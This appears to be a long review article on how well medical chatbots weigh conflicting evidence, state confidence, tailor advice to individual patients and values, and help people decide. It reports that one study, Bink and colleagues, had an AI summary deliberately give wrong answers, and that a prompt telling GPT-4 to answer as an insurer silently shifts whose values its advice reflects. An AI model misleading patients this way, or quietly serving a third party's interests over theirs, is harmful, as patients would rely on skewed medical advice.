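| Model | Calibration error, ordinary instructions (points) | With the warning and both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 |

With ordinary instructions, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were worse calibrated than the older ones, and only Google's improved. The warning accounted for most of the reduction in error, while arguing for both answers made little difference. The extra instructions slightly reduced the older models' accuracy but not the newer models'. A patient could add a similar warning to her question, though Hsiao did not test it on questions like hers.

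ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, none of them medical. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random and always said 25% would have a Brier score of about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

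Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.37, although it was one of the newest. Within each generation, the larger model did better than the smaller ones. This is partly because larger models answer more questions correctly, but size still seems a better guide to calibration than release date.

None of these tests had models state their confidence in a conclusion drawn from conflicting studies. Exam questions have settled answers, but the best answer about a treatment is sometimes "uncertain", which models rarely chose in the MedEvidence test.

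### Three ways to get a confidence level

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, as most of these studies did. But models usually give one between 80 and 100, often a multiple of five, according to *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. Smaller models give high numbers whether or not they are right. If nearly every answer gets a 90, the number can't help a patient decide which answers to check.

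Researchers can also look at a model's internal probabilities. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. If a question has options A to D, researchers can compare the probabilities of the four letters when the model answers. In the test with the right option removed, Llama's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its internal probability for the letter it chose was only 28%, barely better than a random guess. GPT-4o's internal probability was 88%, slightly higher than its stated 86%, so checking it wouldn't have exposed the model's overconfidence.

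Internal probabilities are also harder to use for a long answer about treatment, because the same conclusion can be worded in many ways and each wording has its own probability. Patients can't see these probabilities in a chatbot, and researchers are losing access to them. Hsiao reports that Anthropic has never supplied them, Google stopped with Gemini 3, and OpenAI now provides them only in some configurations. Researchers used to prefer internal probabilities to stated confidence, but Hsiao found that stated confidence performed better for subjective judgements on OpenAI's newer models.

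The third way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the conclusions match. If nine out of ten answers say that embryo testing doesn't raise the chance of a baby, that suggests a confidence of 90%. Anyone can do this, but it takes longer, and someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Repeating the question also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so ten matching answers are only weak reassurance.

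### How readers interpret certainty

A well-calibrated model is of little use if readers misunderstand how sure it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, all now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would rate the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking the answers by the models' internal probabilities would put the right one higher 75% to 78% of the time.

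Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at spotting errors. This is a particular problem with deep research reports, whose length may make them more convincing than they should be.

People trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged the answers more accurately. They still didn't choose the right answer more often, probably because most of them didn't know the subject. A patient in that position would at least know which answers to take to her doctor.

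Hedging can improve people's own answers, as *I’m Not Sure, But…* (2024) found in an experiment with 404 people. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. In two of the groups, the system hedged half of its answers:

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
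| "I'm not sure, but…" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "There is uncertainty, but…" or similar on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

The first-person wording clearly helped, but the improvement with the impersonal wording could have been due to chance. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't signal that an answer was more likely to be wrong. The hedges helped mainly by making people rely less on a system that was no better than a coin toss. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the same random hedges could easily have made people less accurate.

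Giving people more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Some saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some for each step of the reasoning, and some for each word. None of these scores made people more accurate than showing no score.

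Some of the displays may have encouraged misplaced trust. People who saw word-by-word scores agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without scores. People who saw a score for each step clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and did fewer web searches. The scores came from a model that was often confident when wrong, and half of the answers in the experiment were wrong.

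### The cost of hedging everything

If a chatbot hedges every answer, people can't use its hedges to tell which answers are less certain. Hedging can also put people off. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to rely on the system, and one complained that it was "very non-committal".

General warnings can lower people's trust in chatbots without making them more confident about when to use one. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either the usual one-line disclaimer or detailed cards about the risks of chatbots. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Confidence about deciding when to use a chatbot was slightly lower with the cards (3.85, compared with 3.97), a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment didn't measure whether people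 made better decisions about when to trust a chatbot.

Withholding uncertain answers also means losing some correct ones. The invented model gives 90% confidence for half of its answers and 34% for the rest. If it withheld every answer below 50%, it would avoid 33 wrong answers in every 100 but also lose 17 right ones. Boie and colleagues point out that no single cut-off suits every purpose. Someone thinking of stopping an epilepsy drug has more to lose from a wrong answer than someone choosing between two brands of vitamin, so her chatbot should use a higher cut-off.

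A hedge is most useful when it identifies what is uncertain. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 for a general "please consult a doctor" that doesn't address the specific uncertainty. For full marks, an answer must explain the main source of uncertainty and, where relevant, suggest a step that would reduce it or explain why nothing can yet.

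By that standard, "Results vary, so speak to your clinic" would be a poor answer for the 42-year-old. A better answer would be that the main trial in women her age had only 100 participants, that chance could explain the difference in births, and that a larger trial of the same test would help settle the question. It could also mention that her clinic can count her embryos now, and that she would learn more about her own chances from that count than from another literature search.

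## From average results to one person

A chatbot could report every study correctly, weigh the evidence well and state the right degree of confidence, and still give a patient bad advice. Trials measure average effects in groups of people. To advise one person, a chatbot has to estimate what a treatment would do for someone like her, and then consider what matters to her.

### The same treatment at different risks

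The same relative effect helps more people when their risk is high, but side effects may be just as common when it is low. In this invented example, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter and causes serious bleeding in 2 out of 100 people, whatever their risk of a heart attack:

| | Higher-risk patient | Lower-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a heart attack without the drug | 20% | 4% |
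| Risk with the drug | 15% | 3% |
| Heart attacks prevented per 100 people | 5 | 1 |
| Serious bleeds caused per 100 people | 2 | 2 |
| People who must take the drug to prevent one heart attack | 20 | 100 |

A chatbot could truthfully tell both patients that the drug cuts their risk by a quarter. But the lower-risk patient would do better without it unless she thinks a heart attack is more than twice as bad as a serious bleed.

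The example assumes that the relative effect is the same for everyone. That is often a reasonable starting point, but it can fail, as it does for surgery on narrowed neck arteries, which helps some patients and appears to harm others. Applicability is how well a study's result holds for a person who may differ from its participants. Several things can limit it:

- **Age.** An older patient may have more to gain because her risk is higher, but she may also be more prone to side effects. A trial in people in their fifties can't show how these balance out at 85.
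- **Other illness.** If a drug takes five years to prevent many heart attacks, someone with advanced lung disease may live long enough to get the side effects but not the benefit.
- **Earlier treatment.** A cancer that has returned after one drug may respond differently to the next, so a trial in relapsed patients can be a poor guide to a first treatment.

Almost no patient matches a trial's participants exactly, so a chatbot that rejected every imperfect match would have almost no evidence left. Before discounting a trial, it should explain why a particular difference between the patient and the participants would change the result. Kidneys that clear a drug slowly are a good reason to expect more side effects, but living in a different country usually isn't a good reason to expect a different result.

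### Finding the relevant facts in a medical record

To judge whether research applies to a patient, a chatbot needs the right facts about that patient. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find such facts in the records of 80 patients at a Berlin heart centre. All had a severely narrowed aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. A team of specialists had chosen open surgery for 24 patients and a new valve inserted through a thin tube for 56. European guidelines base this choice on age, surgical risk, other illnesses and anatomy.

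The researchers gave nine models either the original medical reports or a short summary that physicians had prepared. They measured the models' agreement with the specialists using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A simple percentage would have overstated the models' performance, because a program that always recommended the tube procedure would agree with the specialists 70% of the time.

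DeepSeek-R1, the best model with the original reports, had a kappa of only 0.22. Adding a summary of the guidelines raised this to 0.40. When the models received both the guidelines and the physicians' summaries, the highest kappa was 0.63, although some models still did no better than chance. A simple flowchart based on the guidelines did about as well as the best models.

Some mistakes were about the patient rather than the medicine. PaLM 2, an older Google model, recommended the tube procedure for a 56-year-old man because of severe frailty and previous heart surgery, neither of which he had.

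The summaries may have helped because they were shorter and because they followed the template of the specialists' own meeting record, which includes surgical risk scores. The original reports given to the models did not include that record, so some of the improvement may have come from extra information. The reports were in German, and most of the models are now old. Roeschl and colleagues acknowledge that newer reasoning models may do better.

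They also warn that patients asking for a second opinion are likely to get results like those from the original reports, because patients can't easily write a good summary themselves. Patients can reduce this risk by first asking the chatbot to list the facts about them that matter for the decision, and then checking the list. The 56-year-old man, for example, could have caught the error about heart surgery, because he knew he had never had any.

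### Too much data and too little

*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), describes a test by Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler. He gave ChatGPT's new health feature data on 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. The grade rose to a D when he added his medical records, and it ranged from F to B when he kept repeating the question. Claude gave him grades ranging from C to B−.

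Fowler's doctor said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen his body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates are 13% too low on average. His recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated this as a change in his health. In some conversations it failed to retain his age and sex.

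This was one man's test of an early version, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings. There is also no standard letter grade for heart health, so some variation was likely. But a chatbot that can't give a meaningful grade should refuse to give one. Fowler had better results with narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children.

Fowler's other test shows what can happen when a chatbot has too few facts. In *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*, he asked Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, to score 12 real ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025. Wachter gave four answers full marks and four a failing score, and the average was 6.5 out of 10.

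One of the perfect scores went to an answer for someone with a cough who had described the symptoms, their severity and when they began. Another person wrote only that a friend had fainted and had pain in the upper abdomen. ChatGPT listed possible causes without asking how the friend was now or whether he had fully lost consciousness. Wachter gave that answer a 6. He gave a 1 to an answer that promoted two anti-parasite drugs to a man with a testicular tumour without mentioning that standard treatment cures about 95% of testicular cancers.

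Fowler picked the conversations and only one doctor scored them, so the average is weak evidence about ChatGPT's answers in general. The contrast between the cough and the fainting is more useful. Wachter advises people to give as much detail as they can, but points out that a patient may not know which details matter. A good adviser would ask for the missing details, but models tend to give overconfident answers without them.

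### Revising advice when the patient changes

A patient's condition can also change after the chatbot gives advice. Joe Riley's leukaemia, for example, went from needing only check-ups to needing treatment. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to test how models revise their judgements. At several points in each patient's stay, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. It made each estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with its previous estimate included.

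Seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error grew in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

The researchers then kept the patient's data the same and changed only the earlier estimate. When they raised it from 10% to 90%, the model's new estimate rose by an average of 26 points. The researchers had made up the earlier estimates, so they contained no extra information about the patient. Some influence could be reasonable with a real earlier estimate, because it may reflect information the model no longer has.

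They also changed the breathing measurements to make patients look better or worse by matching amounts:

| Strength of the change | Rise in estimated risk when breathing worsened (points) | Fall when it improved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 |

The model usually adjusted its estimates in the right direction, but it adjusted them more after bad news than after good news. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the gap disappeared for slight changes but remained for moderate and strong ones. A recovering patient who relies on a model like this could be slow to learn that she no longer needs a treatment.

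Warning the model that its earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated slightly reduced the estimate's influence but made the average error a little larger.

These results come from small open models, and most of the detailed experiments used only one, Qwen3-8B. The models were also poor at the task even without the previous estimate. Qwen3-8B then scored 54.5 on a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, where guessing scores 50. The leading chatbots may revise their advice better. Still, a patient whose condition has changed loses little by starting a new conversation, with any memory feature off, and giving all the current facts but not the chatbot's earlier conclusion.

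### When the right choice depends on values

Even a perfect estimate of what a treatment would do for one person may not settle whether she should have it, because in a preference-sensitive decision the best choice depends on what she values. Embryo testing is one example, since some women care most about avoiding another miscarriage.

Suppose chemotherapy after surgery raises the chance of surviving five years from 80% to 84%, but leaves 20% of patients with permanently numb fingers. Anna, who is retired, thinks numb fingers would be 5% as bad as dying, while Ben, a professional violinist, thinks they would be 30% as bad.

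| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per 100 people | 4 | 4 |
| Cases of numbness per 100 people | 20 | 20 |
| How bad numbness is compared with death | 5% | 30% |
| Harm from numbness, counted as deaths | 1 | 6 |
| Better choice | Chemotherapy | No chemotherapy |

The break-even point is 4/20, or 20%. Anna and Ben have the same cancer and have read the same trials, but they should choose differently.

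Few people could give such a percentage offhand. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard gamble, a method doctors could use to work it out. Ben would choose between living with numb fingers and taking a gamble that would either restore him to full health or kill him. The doctor would change the odds until Ben had no preference. If that happened at a 70% chance of full health, he would rate numbness as 30% as bad as death. People's answers can depend on how the doctor words the question, so the number is only a rough guide.

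Yu and colleagues also show how easily a prompt can change whose values a model's advice reflects. They gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short for his age and might gain little or no height from two years of daily hormone injections. They told it to respond as the boy's doctor, then as an insurance company, then as his parents, and its assessment of the risks and benefits changed with the role. Patients can benefit from this by describing their priorities, but an insurer could also tell its chatbot to respond as an insurance company without informing patients.

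### Four hospital decisions with no single right answer

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, chose four situations in which doctors often disagree. In spring 2025 they put each one to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenEvidence, five times in separate conversations. The table counts each model by the answer it gave most often:

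| Decision | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Give blood to a heart failure patient with borderline anaemia? | 4 | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner before discharge after a bleeding ulcer? | 3 | 3 |
| Discharge a pneumonia patient whose kidney test has got slightly worse? | 3 | 3 |
| Give a temporary blood thinner while a high-risk patient's usual one is on hold for a procedure? | 1 | 5 |

Individual models also gave different answers to the same case. In half of the 24 combinations of model and case, the model gave the same answer all five times. In the least consistent, the answers split three to two.

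Doctors would probably have disagreed too, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any model was wrong. But someone who asks one chatbot once sees only one side of it. None of the models explicitly acknowledged how uncertain these decisions were, and they often didn't ask for more information.

Consistent answers weren't always good ones either. OpenEvidence never changed its answer, but in the ulcer case it was the only model that didn't mention the patient's risk of a stroke. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharging the pneumonia patient all five times and repeatedly misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. In the procedure case, only Grok 3 mentioned that the patient had a higher stroke risk than the people in the main trial. It was also the only model to favour the temporary blood thinner, but in only three of its five answers.

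The pneumonia patient was "eager to go home". The researchers list this preference among the main considerations of only two of the six models, GPT-4o and Grok 3, and both recommended discharge.

### The values in models' recommendations

When a model recommends one option in a decision like these, its choice reflects some weighting of values, even if nobody chose that weighting deliberately. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, estimated these weightings from 50 written dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options that served different values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, or treating people fairly. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American doctors answered each once.

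In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the doctors' votes. But in about 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors. Landon and colleagues found more variation, perhaps because they used older models and very short descriptions.

Chandak and colleagues then worked out which weighting of the four values best explained each model's choices. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of individual doctors. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave the patient's wishes a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group.

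The exact percentages depend on judgements about which values each option serves. When eight physicians relabelled the options, the most important value stayed the same for only half of the models. But GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the doctors. The doctors were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and may not represent the profession, let alone patients.

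Some doctors have equally unusual priorities, but a patient can get a second opinion from a doctor with different ones. Millions of people may use the same model, and they would all get advice with the same leaning.

#### Whether stated preferences change the advice

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how four AI models respond when patients say what they want. Each model received a cancer case and a cardiology case, either with no stated preference or with one of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

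| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a preference (points) | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

Every response acknowledged the patient's preferences, even when the model's rating hardly changed. Basu considers this false reassurance. The paper overstates the problem, though, by describing the rating changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum. The maximum change was 4 points, so the correct range is 13% to 27%.

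It is also unclear how much the ratings should have changed, because a preference for quality of life may not be a reason to give up a treatment that is clearly best. The study used only two cases and relied on the models' own ratings, so it is stronger evidence that models have different defaults than that they fail to account for patients' preferences.

Basu tried several fixes on GPT-5.2. Asking it to list the patient's values first didn't help. Asking it to score each treatment against those values raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four to five out of eight.

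These experiments don't show whether a chatbot would ask about preferences that nobody has mentioned. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health chatbots, includes a score for involving patients in the choice instead of deciding for them. Until chatbots reliably involve patients this way, a patient should state her priorities without waiting to be asked.

### Whether a recommendation can be value-free

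A dispassionate answer ignores the asker's hopes, but the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that nobody can accept or reject a hypothesis without relying on values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, he reasoned that evidence never removes every chance of error, so anyone who accepts a claim must decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgement.

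Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a drug works. A patient could make two mistakes, skipping a drug that works or taking one that doesn't. If she thinks these are equally bad, she should take it. If she thinks having side effects without any benefit would be twice as bad as missing the benefit, she should decline, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. A chatbot that simply says "take it" has decided for her how the two mistakes compare.

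Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. A chatbot could do the same for Anna and Ben. It could tell them that chemotherapy prevents 4 deaths and causes 20 cases of numbness per 100 people, so it is worth having if they think numbness is less than a fifth as bad as death.

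Heather Douglas objects that values enter long before the final decision. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and how cautiously to classify them depended on how much harm a missed danger could do. A chatbot makes similar choices when it selects which outcomes to mention. If it left out numbness, Ben would have no reason to object to chemotherapy.

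Jeffrey's approach is better for a chatbot because a patient can question a trade-off that she can see, although Douglas is right that no summary can be completely free of values. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, makes a similar case about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. She warns that fixed, hidden values in such systems could bring back medicine in which doctors decide for patients, and argues for systems that adapt to each patient's goals.

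Doctors don't always explain the trade-offs well either. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* notes that even the same surgeon may describe risk very differently to different patients. It suggests chatbots could make the core information more consistent and let people explore their options at home, at their own pace and in their own language.

Leaving the choice open would be false balance when the facts nearly settle it, as they did for the man with the testicular tumour.

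## Whether people decide better with a chatbot

A patient can get a good answer from a chatbot and still make a bad decision, for example because she left out a fact that would have changed the answer or overlooked the most important part of it. She can also get a poor answer, distrust it, and make a good decision after asking a doctor. Most experiments on medical chatbots measure only the quality of the answers, so they miss both cases.

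A good decision can still have a bad outcome, as when a woman declines embryo testing for sound reasons and then has a miscarriage. Researchers therefore judge people's choices by comparing them with the ones that doctors or systematic reviews support. This works best for questions with a settled answer, so these trials are weaker evidence about treatments on which studies conflict.

### The Oxford trial

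In a trial in autumn 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford randomised 1,298 UK adults to four groups (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searched the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

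Each person read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined having the symptoms described, such as a persistent headache. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of the listed conditions counted as a correct answer.

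The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | About the same as chatbot users |

The 47% is an estimate from the published odds, which were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among chatbot users. People with a chatbot were clearly worse at naming a relevant condition, but the groups didn't differ significantly in their choice of care, which matters more. Bean and colleagues conclude on the trial's website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement, but the results support this only for naming conditions.

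News reports presented the second result as a finding about chatbots alone. Riddle (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that only 43% of people made the right decision after consulting the AI. That figure appears to be the average for all four groups, including the people who had no chatbot.

#### Where the right answer got lost

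The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people. One reason is that people left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean told Riddle.

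People also often left the model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. By comparison, 39% of the conditions on people's final lists were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The models were partly at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to get emergency care.

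The trial used models that are now old. Its participants didn't have to choose a treatment or weigh studies, and they had nothing at stake beyond a payment of £2.25. A woman who has been through months of fertility treatment will probably remember to mention her age and number of embryos. But she may be no better than the participants at telling which of a chatbot's claims are wrong, and conflicting studies make that harder.

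The Oxford team also repeated the experiment with AI systems playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results for each scenario barely predicted the human results. Several experiments on sycophancy also used simulated patients, so real patients might get quite different results.

### Trials of other tools

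A chatbot may be the wrong tool for judging urgency. In the trial *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people judged how urgently a case needed care, consulted either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and then judged again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. The difference came mainly from minor problems that people could treat at home, which they recognised more often after using Ada (36.9%, up from 13.1%) and less often after using ChatGPT (8.1%, down from 16.3%).

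When people were wrong at first and Ada gave them the right advice, only 37% switched to the right answer. Among people who were right at first, 72% kept their answer after Ada gave them the wrong advice.

These rates show how much good advice can go to waste. Suppose 50 out of 100 people would choose correctly on their own, and all of them consult an adviser that is right 80% of the time. If they respond as Ada's users did, and nobody abandons a right choice after hearing it confirmed, the result is:

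| First choice | Advice | People | Choose correctly in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **62** |

If everyone had followed the advice, 80 would have chosen correctly. Scepticism protects people from bad advice but makes good advice less useful, so patients need some way to tell which answers to doubt.

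#### A trial with treatment questions

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people to do this. Their 261 participants searched the web to answer one of three questions that Cochrane reviews had settled, including whether antioxidants help women with fertility problems. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI summary, and the researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer whenever someone tried to get a direct one. A third group saw the same summary and could talk to a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but didn't answer the question itself.

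The coaching did not significantly increase the number of correct answers, and people didn't search more. Bink and colleagues offer two main reasons: talking to the coach took time away from reading the search results, and people favoured positive information about the treatments. Some participants also found the coach's questions frustrating because they wanted a quick answer.

The task was meant to take about seven minutes and paid £1, so participants had little reason to check carefully. Someone about to spend thousands on embryo testing has much more reason to. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will spot a wrong answer just because they have been told how.

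#### Trials with patients

Trials with real patients have mostly tested how well a chatbot prepares people for an appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers compared two ways of setting up Gemini 2.5 Flash for people about to see a doctor. One version had minimal instructions. The other asked about the person's situation, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary.

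| | Structured version | Minimal version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Conversations that doctors rated comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |

Both groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either version is better than none. The trial randomised 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that counted. Just 59 later reported having had an appointment, too few to show whether the appointments went better.

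Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings of the same conversations. Someone who feels well prepared may therefore have had a poor conversation. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which users say that AI helped them.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of 2,069 patients, some of whom used a purpose-built chatbot that took their medical history and wrote a report for the specialist. Their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used it. Chatbot users also found communication easier, and specialists rated the coordination of care much higher. However, the chatbot was mainly meant to inform the doctor, not to help the patient choose between treatments.

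#### Newer models without users

Newer models may give better answers, but researchers have mostly tested them without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The product handled typical strokes correctly, but in some cases of a dangerous diabetes complication it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. OpenAI told Riddle that the test didn't reflect how people use the product.

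*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported better results on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of responses to high-risk cases, and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The two studies used different cases, so comparing them doesn't show how much the technology has improved. Neither shows what patients would have done with the answers. In the Oxford trial, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions when tested without users, but that didn't help the people who used it.

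### How readily people trust a wrong answer

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people short answers to medical questions from an online health service. Some answers came from doctors and others from an older language model. Four physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy.

Participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the AI's advice. In one part of the study, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right only about half the time. Participants also found the less accurate AI answers as easy to understand as the accurate ones, so they couldn't use clarity to judge which to trust.

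The paper's title overstates the case a little. The physicians could rate an answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer with three "maybes" counted as low accuracy. Some of the answers that people "over-trusted" may therefore have been incomplete rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison, because some were garbled and full of typing errors.

Other research suggests that people are more selective. In *But it sounded confident*, participants mostly agreed with accurate advice, but they were very sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios and fairly trusting of it in others. A review of earlier studies, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reports experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's.

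Those experiments measured intentions, which can differ from what people do. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) asked people what they had done. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, about 48% had followed the advice and only 19% had checked it elsewhere. Both figures were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. With only 63 chatbot users, the percentages are uncertain.

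### What people would do otherwise

In the Oxford trial, people who mostly used a search engine did at least as well as those who used a chatbot. But search engines now often put an AI summary above the results, according to MD Anderson's *Tips for using AI to find cancer information* (2025), so someone who avoids chatbots may still read an AI's answer first.

Doctors can ask about details that patients don't know to mention, but visits are too short to go through several conflicting trials. Tan and colleagues put a typical primary care visit at 15 to 20 minutes in the United States, and often 10 minutes or less in the UK and Japan. Patients may also have to wait for an appointment. *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* (Schoening and Cotliar, 2026) cites an average wait of 31 days in 15 large American metropolitan areas.

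Patients also forget much of what they hear. Schoening and Cotliar describe a study in which 44 people who saw a neurosurgeon correctly recalled only about 25% of the medical information the next day. A patient can ask a chatbot to explain the same thing repeatedly at home, once the shock has passed.

Doctors' judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment on diagnosis in which doctors using a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. However, the experiment used written cases, which already contain the facts, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find them by asking. Many conversations in the Oxford trial went wrong at that step. Some clinics also have a financial interest in which treatment the patient chooses.

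None of these trials compared patients who used a chatbot with patients who took the same treatment question to a doctor. That comparison would be the most useful for someone with access to both.

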